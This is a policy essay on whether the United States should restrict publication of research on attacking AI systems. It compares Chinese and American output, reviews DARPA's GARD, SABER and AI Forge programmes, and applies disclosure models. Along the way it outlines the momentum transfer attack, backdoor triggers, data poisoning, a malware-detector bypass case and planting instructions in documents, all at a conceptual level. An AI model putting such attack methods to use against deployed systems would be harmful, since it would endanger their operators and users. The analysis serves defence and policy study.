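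## Would it help if the United States stopped publishing while China did not?

An American ban on publishing attack research could deny the Chinese military only what Americans would otherwise have published. Researchers in China already publish more of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's CSET, counted English-language papers on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024:

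| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8,984 | 6,064 |
| Share of all papers | 27% | 18% |
| Growth from 2019 to 2024 | 105% | −9% |
| Citations per paper | 25.9 | 43.3 |
| Highly cited papers | 1,084 | 854 |
| Share of highly cited papers | 32% | 26% |
| Citations per highly cited paper | 129.2 | 226.4 |

Highly cited papers are the 10% with the most citations in each year. India came third in total output with 3,848 papers, and its output grew almost fivefold.

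Nine of the ten institutions with the most papers are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 and Tsinghua University with 384. The other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. No American university makes the top ten for highly cited papers either. American companies do better. Microsoft published 140 papers, slightly more than the Chinese companies Tencent (128) and Alibaba (125).

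Xidian University, seventh on the list, has apparent ties to Chinese hacking groups, according to ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*. ETO also cautions that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep some of their security research private or publish it on their own websites, where ETO would not find it. The 9% fall in American papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean Americans did less research.

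### Who writes the influential papers?

Multiplying papers by citations per paper reverses the order:

China: 8,984 × 25.9 ≈ 233,000 citations

United States: 6,064 × 43.3 ≈ 263,000 citations

The American lead in citations comes from highly cited papers, which account for about 193,000 of the American citations and 140,000 of the Chinese ones. The remaining papers average about 13 citations each for the United States and 12 for China. If the United States stopped publishing routine papers, foreign readers would therefore lose little that they could not get elsewhere. They would lose more if it withheld the few papers that become widely used, but nobody can reliably identify those before publication.

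The totals also favour older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Chinese output doubled over the period while American output fell, so the Chinese papers are newer on average. The count of highly cited papers avoids this problem by comparing each paper with others from the same year, and China leads that count.

ETO leaves out secret research and papers published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's output. It counts a joint paper once for each country. It assigns authors to the country where they work, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American. ETO acknowledges that deciding which papers belong to a topic involves "judgment calls".

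Citations are weak evidence of military use. Students may cite a survey article thousands of times even if no army ever uses it, and an engineer who adapts a published attack for a classified system has no reason to cite it publicly.

### Would the knowledge appear anyway?

Opponents of a unilateral ban can argue that the United States would give up the benefits of publishing and deny its rivals very little. About 82% of the papers in ETO's count list no American institution. On this view, if Americans stopped publishing, researchers in China, India and Europe would find most of the same weaknesses and publish them.

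A rough calculation gives an idea of the delay. Suppose that groups around the world are working on a problem and one of them would publish a solution after 12 months on average. If the Americans do 18% of the work and stop publishing, the average wait becomes

12 ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 14.6 months

Using the American share of highly cited papers, 26%, it becomes

12 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 16.2 months

So the ban would delay a finding by about three or four months. The actual delay could be longer, because foreign researchers build on American papers, or shorter, because they might put more effort into a problem that Americans had left open. The delay would also vary greatly between problems. If Americans did 90% of the work on some problem, the average wait would rise from one year to ten. The argument that a ban would be futile is therefore much stronger for a typical finding than for one that few people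 outside the United States could make.

Even a short delay in publication can help if the vulnerable model will soon be replaced. If an army plans to replace a drone's recognition model in six months, a paper that reveals a weakness in it today gives an enemy up to six months to exploit it. Publishing four months later would leave at most two. The same delay would hardly matter for a model that stays in service for ten years, and it would not help if the paper would have led the army to replace the model straight away.

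A better objection to the futility argument is that a few American companies control access to some of the strongest models. Their staff can study a model's weights and attack it before release. They can also use their best models to search for attacks, as OpenAI did when it trained an AI to attack GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese researchers cannot easily repeat that work. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic has since opened a later version of Fable to the public.

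This advantage may not last long for any particular model. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of its yearly AI survey, put the leading American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. RANE, a risk-analysis company, reported in July that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws in software. A system that is good at this could well help find ways to fool a model, though the two tasks are different. Nie and colleagues, working in China, also fooled commercial models without access to their weights.

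Papers also leave out much of what an attacker needs to know. RAND's researchers could not reproduce some published attacks, even though reproducing them was their job. A paper gives away less when the attack it describes takes skill that the paper doesn't teach. China has thousands of researchers who already write papers of this kind, so supporters of a ban would have a weak case for keeping papers from China if they argued that publishing less would keep American skill at home. Publishing less might still hold back a small group with little experience.

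### Interpretability and attacks on language models

The figures for adversarial machine learning mix attacks on pictures, text and other data. Two wider categories give some idea of how the countries compare on language models and interpretability, though neither measures attacks alone. ETO's *AI safety* data put the United States well ahead, while its data on language models put China ahead:

| | China | United States |
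|---|---|---|
| AI safety: papers | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| AI safety: growth | 365% | 66% |
| AI safety: highly cited papers | 916 | 1,643 |
| Language models: papers | 37,377 | 19,925 |
| Language models: highly cited papers | 3,128 | 2,837 |
| Language models: citations per paper | 37.3 | 80.3 |

A ban might therefore delay safety research longer than adversarial machine learning. But the first category is very loose. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that it is meant to include anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. The second covers everything about language models, most of which has nothing to do with attacking them. In ETO's figures for language models, China again has more papers and the United States has more citations, about 1.6 million to China's 1.4 million.

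Newer figures suggest that the American lead in safety research is shrinking, but they differ on how fast. *Nathan Goes to China*, an article from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, cites a database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a sudden reversal at six large conferences in papers on "responsible AI", a category that also includes fairness and privacy. In 2024, American researchers had 788 such papers and Chinese researchers had 322. In 2025, the Americans had 394 and the Chinese 812. American research is unlikely to have fallen by half in one year, so a change in how papers were matched to countries may explain part of the swing.

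Interpretability is a large field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026, found 657 interpretability papers, compared with 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three companies together account for at most a tenth. The analysis doesn't sort papers by country, and it misses the reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears.

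The companies matter more than their share of papers suggests, because only they can study the internals of their best models. If Anthropic stopped publishing what it finds inside Claude, nobody in China could repeat the work without stealing the weights. But a steering direction for Claude is of little use without those weights. The general method is much more useful to a rival, and researchers can develop it on open-weight models, which China is well placed to do. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* observes that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, while China apparently shares its best. Many of the interpretability experiments described earlier used Alibaba's Qwen.

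This leaves fairly few findings for which an American ban could cause a long delay. The clearest example would be an input that works against a closed model and that the model's developer found by studying its weights. An enemy could use the input without seeing the weights, but might take a long time to find it alone.

### What Chinese groups have contributed

Americans already use attacks and defences invented in China. One of the best known is the momentum attack, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Intel's laboratory in China published in 2018. It improved on the many-step gradient method described earlier. That method produces attacks that work well on the model used to design them but are often too specific to that model to work on others.

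Dong and colleagues' momentum attack keeps a running total of the gradients. If the gradients for one pixel over three steps are +3, +2 and −1, the older method would darken the pixel at the third step because the latest gradient is negative. The momentum attack would keep brightening it because the total, 3 + 2 − 1 = +4, is positive. (The full method first rescales each gradient.) A single odd result from the substitute model therefore has less influence, and the finished picture is more likely to fool other models. The team won both attack contests in a competition that Google researchers organised in 2017. Researchers still commonly use the method as a starting point for transfer attacks, or as a standard to beat.

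Xidian University, the institution with apparent ties to hackers, has also produced a well-known defence. In 2021, Yige Li and colleagues published Neural Attention Distillation, a method for removing backdoors from image-recognition models. The defender copies the suspect model and briefly retrains the copy on a small set of clean pictures. They then train the original to focus on the same parts of each picture as the copy does, which weakens its response to the trigger. In the team's tests, the method needed only 5% of the clean training data. One co-author worked at the University of Illinois, so the paper counts as both American and Chinese under ETO's rule. A ban on American publication could have stopped the paper, or left the team without that co-author.

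Some Chinese work helps users more directly. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter, reports that researchers from a Chinese government institute and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in the AI agent OpenClaw and published a patch. Another Chinese institute released a tool for checking the agent's security. Anyone who runs OpenClaw, including an American, can benefit from this work.

### Reading without contributing

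If the United States kept its own findings secret, it could still read what everyone else published. It would gain in the short run, since it would learn about Chinese attacks without revealing its own, but the drawbacks would come later.

University researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. If they could not publish on attacks, many would probably move to other subjects, and the Pentagon would have fewer people to hire for red teams like SABER's. Foreign researchers would also have less reason to come to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. These figures don't show why the number fell, but a ban on publishing would be unlikely to reverse the decline.

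Unpublished methods also get less testing. Two backdoor detectors did worse in Microsoft's tests than in their inventors' own tests. The Pentagon could pay contractors to test a secret detector, but far fewer people would try to break it. American researchers would also lose influence over which models and weaknesses others study. Chinese researchers have good reasons to test American commercial models, but much less reason to publish what American planners would most like to read about, the weaknesses of models that the Chinese military uses.

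Secrecy would do more damage if researchers thought the government was saving their discoveries for use as weapons. CSET's *Hacking AI* said American attacks on rivals' models could be useful, but warned the government not to alienate the people who develop the technology. Some researchers might refuse to report what they found, or go to work in a country that let them publish it.

Americans would also have to read Chinese research more carefully than they do now. The Cognitive Revolution describes a large Chinese technology company whose AI agent reads American discussions of AI safety and writes a report on them every day, but it found that no American outlet had covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university. At an event it describes, Chinese researchers cited earlier work by American and British safety organisations as an inspiration. This suggests that losing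 access to some American publications would set them back, which favours a ban if the aim is to slow them down. But these organisations work mainly on testing AI and making it safer, so a ban could also slow Chinese work that Americans want to succeed.

### Would China keep publishing?

The plan also depends on China continuing to publish. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (商务部, 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through academic papers or open-source releases. China's state news agency reported that companies wanting to release AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as they applied (Xinhua, 2026).

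Parts of the draft are stricter. According to Xinhua, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that it would also ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence and could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more. Neither report mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning or interpretability.

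The exemption covers technology that is already public, so it is not entirely clear whether it protects a researcher who wants to publish a controlled method for the first time. If officials treated that first paper as an export, China could keep its most sensitive findings secret while continuing to publish thousands of ordinary ones. ETO's count would barely change, and Americans who relied on Chinese papers might not notice what was missing.

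## What has the US government released, and what does it keep secret?

The United States publishes some of its research on attacking AI and keeps some secret, and DARPA has funded both kinds. In 2021 the agency released a collection of attacks and testing tools for anyone to download for free. Less than four years later, it was recruiting a red team whose members would need security clearances for field tests and DARPA's approval to publish.

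### What GARD gave away

The free tools came from GARD, the programme for defending AI systems against deception. DARPA (2021) announced them in December. Five organisations built them together: IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the contractor Two Six Technologies, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

The part most useful to an attacker is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of ready-made code for attacking and defending models. It covers adversarial examples, data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks. Academics were already using the library to share code before GARD began, and DARPA paid to add datasets and ways to measure results. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, told the Open Source Initiative that developers should have "access to all the standard attacks" so they could test their own systems.

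Armory is for people who test models, including models their organisation has bought. It runs attacks from ART against a defended model in a set scenario, and the tester can then change the scenario and run them again. For example, if a company sells software meant to recognise road signs even with stickers on them, a tester could run a known sticker attack, then move the sticker, enlarge it or dim the light, and see whether the software still recognises the signs. DARPA had noticed that developers often expected a defence to work against many kinds of attack, even though a small variation defeated it.

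APRICOT is a dataset that helps researchers reproduce physical patch attacks on object detectors. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", which are defences its researchers already knew were broken. Each uses a common idea for protecting a model, and students have to work out why it fails.

All of this could also help a rival. Working code removes much of the difficulty RAND's researchers had in reproducing attacks from papers. People can use the test dummies to learn how to find the flaw in a defence, which an attacker also has to do. But researchers had already published most of the attacks in the library, so GARD mainly made known methods easier to use. None of the tools shows how to fool a particular American drone or vehicle.

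### Draper's reasons

When DARPA released the tools, Draper said that he was copying cryptographers, who had found that "letting people take a run at things" improves the technology. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the key secret. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible values. The designer can tell everyone how the method works and still calculate how long it would take to guess the key.

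AI has nothing like this, as Draper acknowledged in his interview with the Open Source Initiative. He said that practice was ahead of theory, and that he would like an equivalent of key length for a model's security. GARD was meant to supply some of that theory. DARPA's official programme page, *GARD*, lists theoretical foundations among the programme's goals, along with defences against broad categories of attack instead of one attack at a time.

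A model doesn't really have a key either. Its weights are the closest equivalent, but an attack designed on a substitute model can work without them. Publishing an attack method therefore does more harm in AI than in cryptography, where a sound system stays secure even when everyone knows the method. The comparison works better for defences. AI researchers have reason to distrust a defence that only its inventor has tested, for reasons similar to those that make cryptographers distrust a cipher that only its inventor has tried to break.

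Draper's other reasons depend less on this comparison. He was also worried about civilian systems. In a city full of self-driving cars, an enemy could stop traffic by causing crashes. Secret defences would not help carmakers, railways or operators of other infrastructure unless the government shared the defences with them.

He also pointed out that allies buy and exchange software. If American software is safe and Canadian software has holes, he asked, "what good is that when we put them all together?" Governments can share secrets with allies, but sharing them with every company whose code ends up in an allied system is much harder. GARD itself was international. IBM's team in Ireland worked on ART, and foreign universities could apply for funding.

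Draper also hoped to get defences for AI into use before large-scale attacks began. People had connected the world's computers before they thought much about security, and defenders had been catching up ever since. He did not expect any one defence to last. If most developers used ART, he argued, researchers could answer each new attack with a new defence, and everyone could quickly install it. A carmaker could do that by updating its cars over the internet, but an army might take much longer to test the new defence and load it onto drones in the field.

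Draper meant these tools to meet only some of the military's needs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reported that the military was among the intended users, but that a related programme would focus on the military more specifically. The article did not name that programme, and it probably wasn't SABER, which DARPA opened to bidders only in 2025.

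### Two public catalogues of attacks

Two public references give an overview of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hackers' methods. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, such as preparing an attack or gaining access to a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, publishes a taxonomy called AI 100-2, which it revised in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and discusses possible defences.

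The ATLAS entry on "black-box transfer" is typical of what an attacker can learn from the catalogue. It describes how to practise on substitute models in about as much detail as the earlier explanation of transfer. It leaves out which substitutes resemble a given drone's model, how large a change to make, and how to print the result.

NIST treats backdoors similarly. It describes the first well-known experiment, in which researchers put a small patch on some training pictures and changed their labels, so the model learned to give the wrong label whenever the patch appeared. It then cites the original paper and many later ones. The references are probably more useful to a serious attacker than the description, but a search engine would find most of the same papers.

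Both catalogues are most useful to somebody who doesn't yet know what to look for. An official buying a recognition system could use them to ask the supplier whether it has considered poisoned data. Chinese military researchers who already write about data pollution and backdoors would learn little from them.

ATLAS also contains case studies, some more specific. One describes how security researchers in 2019 got past a malware detector made by Cylance. They worked out how the product scored files and found text that made a malicious file look harmless when added to it. The case study names the product and describes the steps, but it appeared after the researchers had announced their discovery.

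### A version for military testers

The Pentagon has since adapted ART for its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of tools for testing AI. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes a public library of attacks selected from ART and adapted for testing military models. HEART classifies attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, how they change the input, and whether they need white-box or black-box access. It also has an application for testers who write little code.

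A tester worried about printed patches can therefore leave out attacks that require control of every pixel. HEART also records details of how each test was done, which makes the result easier for others to check.

A rival can read HEART and learn which attacks American testers consider important enough to include. It could then look for attacks that HEART omits. This would be only a rough guide, because the Pentagon can run other tests without announcing them. To learn how a military model performed, the rival would also need the results, or a copy of the model to test.

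### SABER behind closed doors

HEART provides general testing tools, while SABER will produce evidence of how real systems fail. SABER's red team attacks an American vehicle and drone, so a full account of a successful test could be almost as useful to an enemy as to the Pentagon.

Several contractors can develop SABER's attacks. A single contractor will combine them into a toolkit, which a government red team will use in field exercises while a separate Blue Team runs the vehicle and the drone. DARPA told bidders to expect exercises of at least seven days, the first on the West Coast and the next on the East. The red team will also lead the writing of procedures for using the attacks. It will be judged on how far it degrades the systems and the decisions of the people supervising them, and DARPA will record how much computing power the team uses.

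SABER operates at SECRET, the middle of the three main American classification levels. Everyone in the exercises needs a clearance at that level or higher, and a lead contractor must be able to store secret data before it wins a contract. Techniques classified above SECRET are out of scope, but DARPA told bidders that experience with them was worth mentioning. That suggests DARPA thought some bidders might already have worked on such techniques, although its answer to bidders does not describe any.

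DARPA also classes SABER as non-fundamental research. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and classify it when national security requires control.

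Because SABER falls outside this definition, DARPA can require its review and approval before researchers submit any paper, even if the work involved no classified information. This matters because DARPA expects the red team can do "likely a good amount" of research in unclassified settings between exercises. Universities can join as subcontractors, and foreign professors and students who are permanent US residents can take part in some of the work, but the university must have a plan to keep non-citizens away from anything classified.

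DARPA did not give bidders a reason for the secrecy, and told those with detailed questions to request a classification guide. The most likely reason is that the results would show an enemy which attacks work on American equipment. The government may also want to use the attacks itself. DARPA expects SABER's results to be taken over by organisations including the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an army office that simulates threats, and US Cyber Command, which defends American networks and attacks foreign ones.

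Even so, DARPA has published a good deal about SABER. Bidders asked about a hundred questions, and the answers are online. A rival can learn from these answers and Bastian's slides roughly what equipment the test systems carry and what kinds of attack DARPA plans to try, but not which attacks succeeded. DARPA had to reveal this outline so that companies could decide whether to bid.

### AI Forge and its terms

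In June 2026 DARPA launched AI Forge, which is much closer to GARD. The programme pays universities to work on problems that matter for national security but offer companies little immediate profit. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation, and CAISI, the AI-testing centre at NIST, is a close partner. DARPA drew up the first list of problems after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies.

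The list had 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (making sure a system reliably does what its operators intend). One challenge is to build models that withstand data poisoning even when nobody can check all the training data. It reflects Souly and colleagues' finding that a few files may be enough to poison a model. Another is to defend against an AI attacker that probes a system thousands of times a second and learns from the answers.

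A rival could read the list as a guide to what American officials think they cannot yet do. For example, in the challenge on continual learning, DARPA argues that models that keep learning in the field are worth the risk because periodic retraining is often too slow. It then explains that an enemy could slowly poison the data these models learn from. But the challenge does not name any system that works this way or give a method for poisoning one.

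#### What the researchers may publish

AI Forge's terms are much more open than SABER's. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities about their interests and facilities, described the work as "fundamental AI research". DARPA intended the results to be shared, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing", among the universities, AI companies and government agencies in the programme's forum. It told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to reply.

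Later terms are firmer. *About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, says applicants' projects should use permissive open-source licences. It encourages Apache 2.0, a common licence that lets anyone who receives the code use, change and share it. Researchers may choose a similar licence if the government approves. All proposed work must also meet the requirements for fundamental research.

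An open-source licence sets out what people may do with code once they have it, and does not oblige researchers to put that code on the internet. But the forum's website lists 129 participating institutions, and any of them could legally pass on code released to them under Apache 2.0. A result shared that widely would be hard to keep from a determined foreign intelligence service, even if nobody formally published it.

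The request to universities also allowed for more sensitive work. DARPA asked whether they could handle classified information or controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts without classifying. It also asked which contract terms, including restrictions on publication, usually slowed negotiations. These questions do not mean that AI Forge will impose such restrictions, and they are hard to reconcile with the label of fundamental research. DARPA may only have wanted to learn which universities could later join other programmes.

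DARPA is stricter about who does the research than about who can use it. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them, and permanent residents also have to go through the approval process. These restrictions can still matter if the results will be open, because project members could see unfinished work and AI Forge also gives universities access to the companies' models and computing power.

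Projects last up to a year, and those in the first round were capped at $1.5 million each. DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its request, so the terms do not seem to have put universities off. When GovSignals compiled the questions and answers, the website's counters still showed no active projects and no published outcomes, so it is too early to know how much of the work will be made public.

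#### A fourth field and a new name

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second set is out. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four fields: interpretability, control, adversarial robustness and AI assurance. The new field, assurance, covers how to check difficult results from AI and how to justify continued trust in a system as its mission changes. DARPA's programme page still mentions only the first three fields.

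The robustness challenges have become broader. One is about keeping a mission going as enemies adapt, and the other about restoring secure operation after an attack. The first set had a separate challenge on poisoned training data. Neither new title mentions it, although both are broad enough to include it.

The partner centre at NIST has also changed its name, from CAISI to CAISSI. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to AI systems as "SI systems". The new abbreviation also appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a late-November request for public comments. The change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA cites that order as its reason for revising the wording of *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen,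 2024) this November.

### General methods and particular weaknesses

These programmes suggest a simple rule. The government publishes general methods and keeps the weaknesses of particular systems secret.

| Programme | What it produces | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Defences, testing tools and standard attacks | Public |
| HEART | Attacks selected for testing military models | Public |
| AI Forge | University research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | Fundamental research, with permissive open-source licences |
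| SABER | Attacks tested on a vehicle and a drone, and a toolkit for using them | SECRET programme, with DARPA's approval needed for any publication |

HEART, a library meant for military use, fits the rule. The Pentagon has published it, so a military purpose does not automatically make research secret. A list of the attacks that worked on one particular drone would be treated differently.

But the government does publish the weaknesses of particular commercial products. CAISI's reports on agent hijacking, for example, named models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. NIST also lists a public assessment of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's duties include looking for security flaws and possible backdoors in rival countries' AI.

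The Chinese military can read this information as easily as anyone else. A public warning about DeepSeek's models could also prompt Chinese defence contractors who build on them to protect their tools better. The government evidently thinks warning people who might use Chinese models is more important than that risk. It also reveals less by publishing a success rate than it would by publishing the text of each attack.

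SABER may also be an exception in the other direction, by producing general methods that stay secret. A prospective bidder asked whether DARPA wanted "generic" tools for use against any physical system containing AI, even if they were less effective in operations. DARPA replied that it wanted both operational effects and attacks that work against a variety of systems and components.

Suppose the red team finds a pattern that hides vehicles from most types of detector, including those in civilian cars. By Draper's reasoning, DARPA should tell carmakers about it, probably including foreign ones. Under SABER's terms, the researchers could not publish it without DARPA's approval. DARPA could still allow a paper that left out the results for the American drone, or have someone warn the manufacturers privately. Or it could keep the pattern secret so that American forces could use it against Chinese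 drones.

So a method's generality cannot be the only thing that determines whether the government releases it. Unlike GARD, SABER is mainly about attack instead of defence, and it tests complete systems under realistic conditions. Four programmes are too few to show which of these factors matter, especially as the open programmes are also the defensive ones.

The rule may also have more exceptions than the public record shows, because a secret programme to develop general attacks might leave no public trace. DARPA's remark about techniques above SECRET is weak evidence that such work exists. The record therefore shows that the government publishes many general methods, but not whether it publishes most of those it has.

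AI Forge could soon produce a case that the rule does not settle. Suppose a university team studying robustness finds a new way to plant instructions in documents, and it works on one of the commercial models on GenAI.mil. The method would be general, but it would also be a weakness in a system the Pentagon uses. GovSignals tells applicants to use open licences and to meet "information-protection requirements", but in this case the team might not be able to do both.

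## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

If the university team in that example publishes its new way of planting instructions, a rival's engineers can read the paper, and so can engineers at Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon. Whether the Pentagon ends up safer depends on what each side would have known without the paper and what each can do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for weighing these factors.

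### What each side gets from a paper

A paper gives attackers nothing new if they would have found the result themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers also often argue that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone could use it, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a researcher, but a government cannot decide for the whole field, and Chinese institutions already publish more on adversarial machine learning than American ones do.

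Attackers also have to notice the paper, understand it and turn it into a working attack. Some papers include code that carries out most of the attack, while others describe attacks that require skills or equipment that take years to acquire. A paper about a defence can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detector works can practise getting past it.

Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the paper but not so capable that they didn't need it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". China is probably above this zone for routine findings, but a smaller country's intelligence service could be inside it, so evidence that China would have found an attack anyway does not show that publishing it is harmless.

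How much a paper helps defenders depends, as it does for attackers, on what they already knew and whether they can use it. It also depends on how many people start working on a fix, whether a fix is possible, and how hard it is to install everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Nuclear research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

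Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. But they were mostly considering AI as the attacker's tool. In one of their cases, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. That attack exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. In counter-AI the weakness is in a model, which a company or an army can at least try to retrain. Their framework applies well to counter-AI research, but their conclusion may be too pessimistic for it.

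### When secrecy works

In arguing for the release of GARD's tools, Draper drew on a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, that only a cipher's key should need to be secret. Under this principle, designers should assume that the enemy will learn how their system works, but it doesn't follow that telling the enemy is harmless. If an army already has a drone that fails once an enemy knows its weakness, the designers ignored the principle, but the army still has good reason to keep the weakness secret until it can fix the drone.

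Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

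The value of secrecy depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack, such as an advance across a hidden minefield. Hackers lose little by attacking a firewall or a popular program again and again, and they learn from every failure, so its defenses don't stay secret for long.

Some AI systems are easier for attackers to study than others. Anyone can query a public chatbot repeatedly, whereas an enemy may encounter a drone's recognition model only in combat. The analyst's assistant in the port example is even harder to study, because the foreign navy never sees its summaries. That case resembles surveillance, where Swire thought secrecy helped the defender a great deal, according to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a commentary on a draft of his article.

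Swire concluded that disclosure in a military setting tends to help attackers rather than defenders. An army can identify its own people and order them to install a fix, so it doesn't need to tell everyone else. Disclosure is more useful when a system has many outside users whom nobody can contact privately or give orders.

The Pentagon's commercial models combine features of both settings. The Pentagon can order its staff to stop using Gemini, but it has no authority over Google's other customers, and a secret warning would not reach them. Swire's reasoning supports hiding which model a drone carries, but gives much less support for hiding a general attack method that anyone can test cheaply on public models.

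### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

Publishing software flaws works well largely because software is easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet.

AI models can be harder to fix than ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a workshop of security experts, explains that a model's weaknesses usually come from a complex interaction between its training data and the training method, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal tasks. Sometimes no fix is feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expect owners to keep using some models with known weaknesses and to limit the damage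 in other ways, such as adding checks around them.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model is fixed. When RAND's researchers retrained their radar model on images with reflectors, it recovered almost completely, but only against reflectors like those in the new images. A software patch can also leave a related flaw open, but programmers can usually say which flaw they have closed.

One of the differences helps defenders. Many owners update their models often or adapt them to local data, so an attack that works on one version may fail on another. A published attack can be out of date before a rival uses it, although a fix can also become out of date.

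How quickly a fix spreads depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can change the service for every customer at once, as OpenAI and Google did after researchers extracted part of a model. An army may have to update its drones one by one.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose 1,000 systems have the same weakness and one researcher knows about it. If the researcher tells nobody, there is a probability q that a rival finds the attack while the systems are still in use. Nobody fixes anything, because the defenders don't know. On average, the number of systems exposed to a rival who knows the attack is

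1,000 × q

If the researcher publishes, assume that the rival certainly learns the attack but the defenders fix a share f of the systems. The number exposed is then

1,000 × (1 − f)

Publication lowers exposure when 1 − f is less than q, which is the same as

f > 1 − q

If q is 0.7, not publishing leaves an average of 700 of the 1,000 systems exposed, so publishing helps if defenders then fix more than 30% of all the systems. Publishing leaves 500 exposed if they fix half, but 900 if they fix only a tenth, which is worse than not publishing.

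| Chance that the rival finds the attack anyway (q) | Share of systems that defenders must fix (f) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 80% |
| 0.5 | More than 50% |
| 0.7 | More than 30% |
| 0.9 | More than 10% |

The value of q should include only discoveries the rival keeps secret. If a researcher in another country publishes the attack, defenders learn about it too, and the result is much the same as publishing it in the first place, but with a delay.

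Nobody has measured q or f for attacks on military AI, and both probably vary widely. For a new way to attack public language models, q may be high because many people are looking for such attacks and can easily test their ideas. It may be close to zero for a flaw that only the owner of a classified model can see, in which case publishing the flaw would be justified only if the owner fixed nearly every system.

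### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is private disclosure. A researcher can tell the developers and the Pentagon without telling everyone. Suppose they fix 30% of the systems and the rival still has a 0.7 chance of finding the attack. Average exposure is

1,000 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 490

If publication also gets 30% of the systems fixed, it leaves 700 exposed. It would have to get more than 51% fixed to do better than the private warning. Privately warning more people also makes a leak more likely. If that raises the rival's chance to 0.8, the private warning leaves an average of 560 systems exposed, and publication would have to get more than 44% fixed to do better.

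Publication helps defenders more than a private warning only if it leads to more repairs. It might do so because a paper reaches owners of affected systems whom the researcher doesn't know about and embarrasses companies that would otherwise do nothing. Researchers can also warn the developer first and publish once it has had time to respond.

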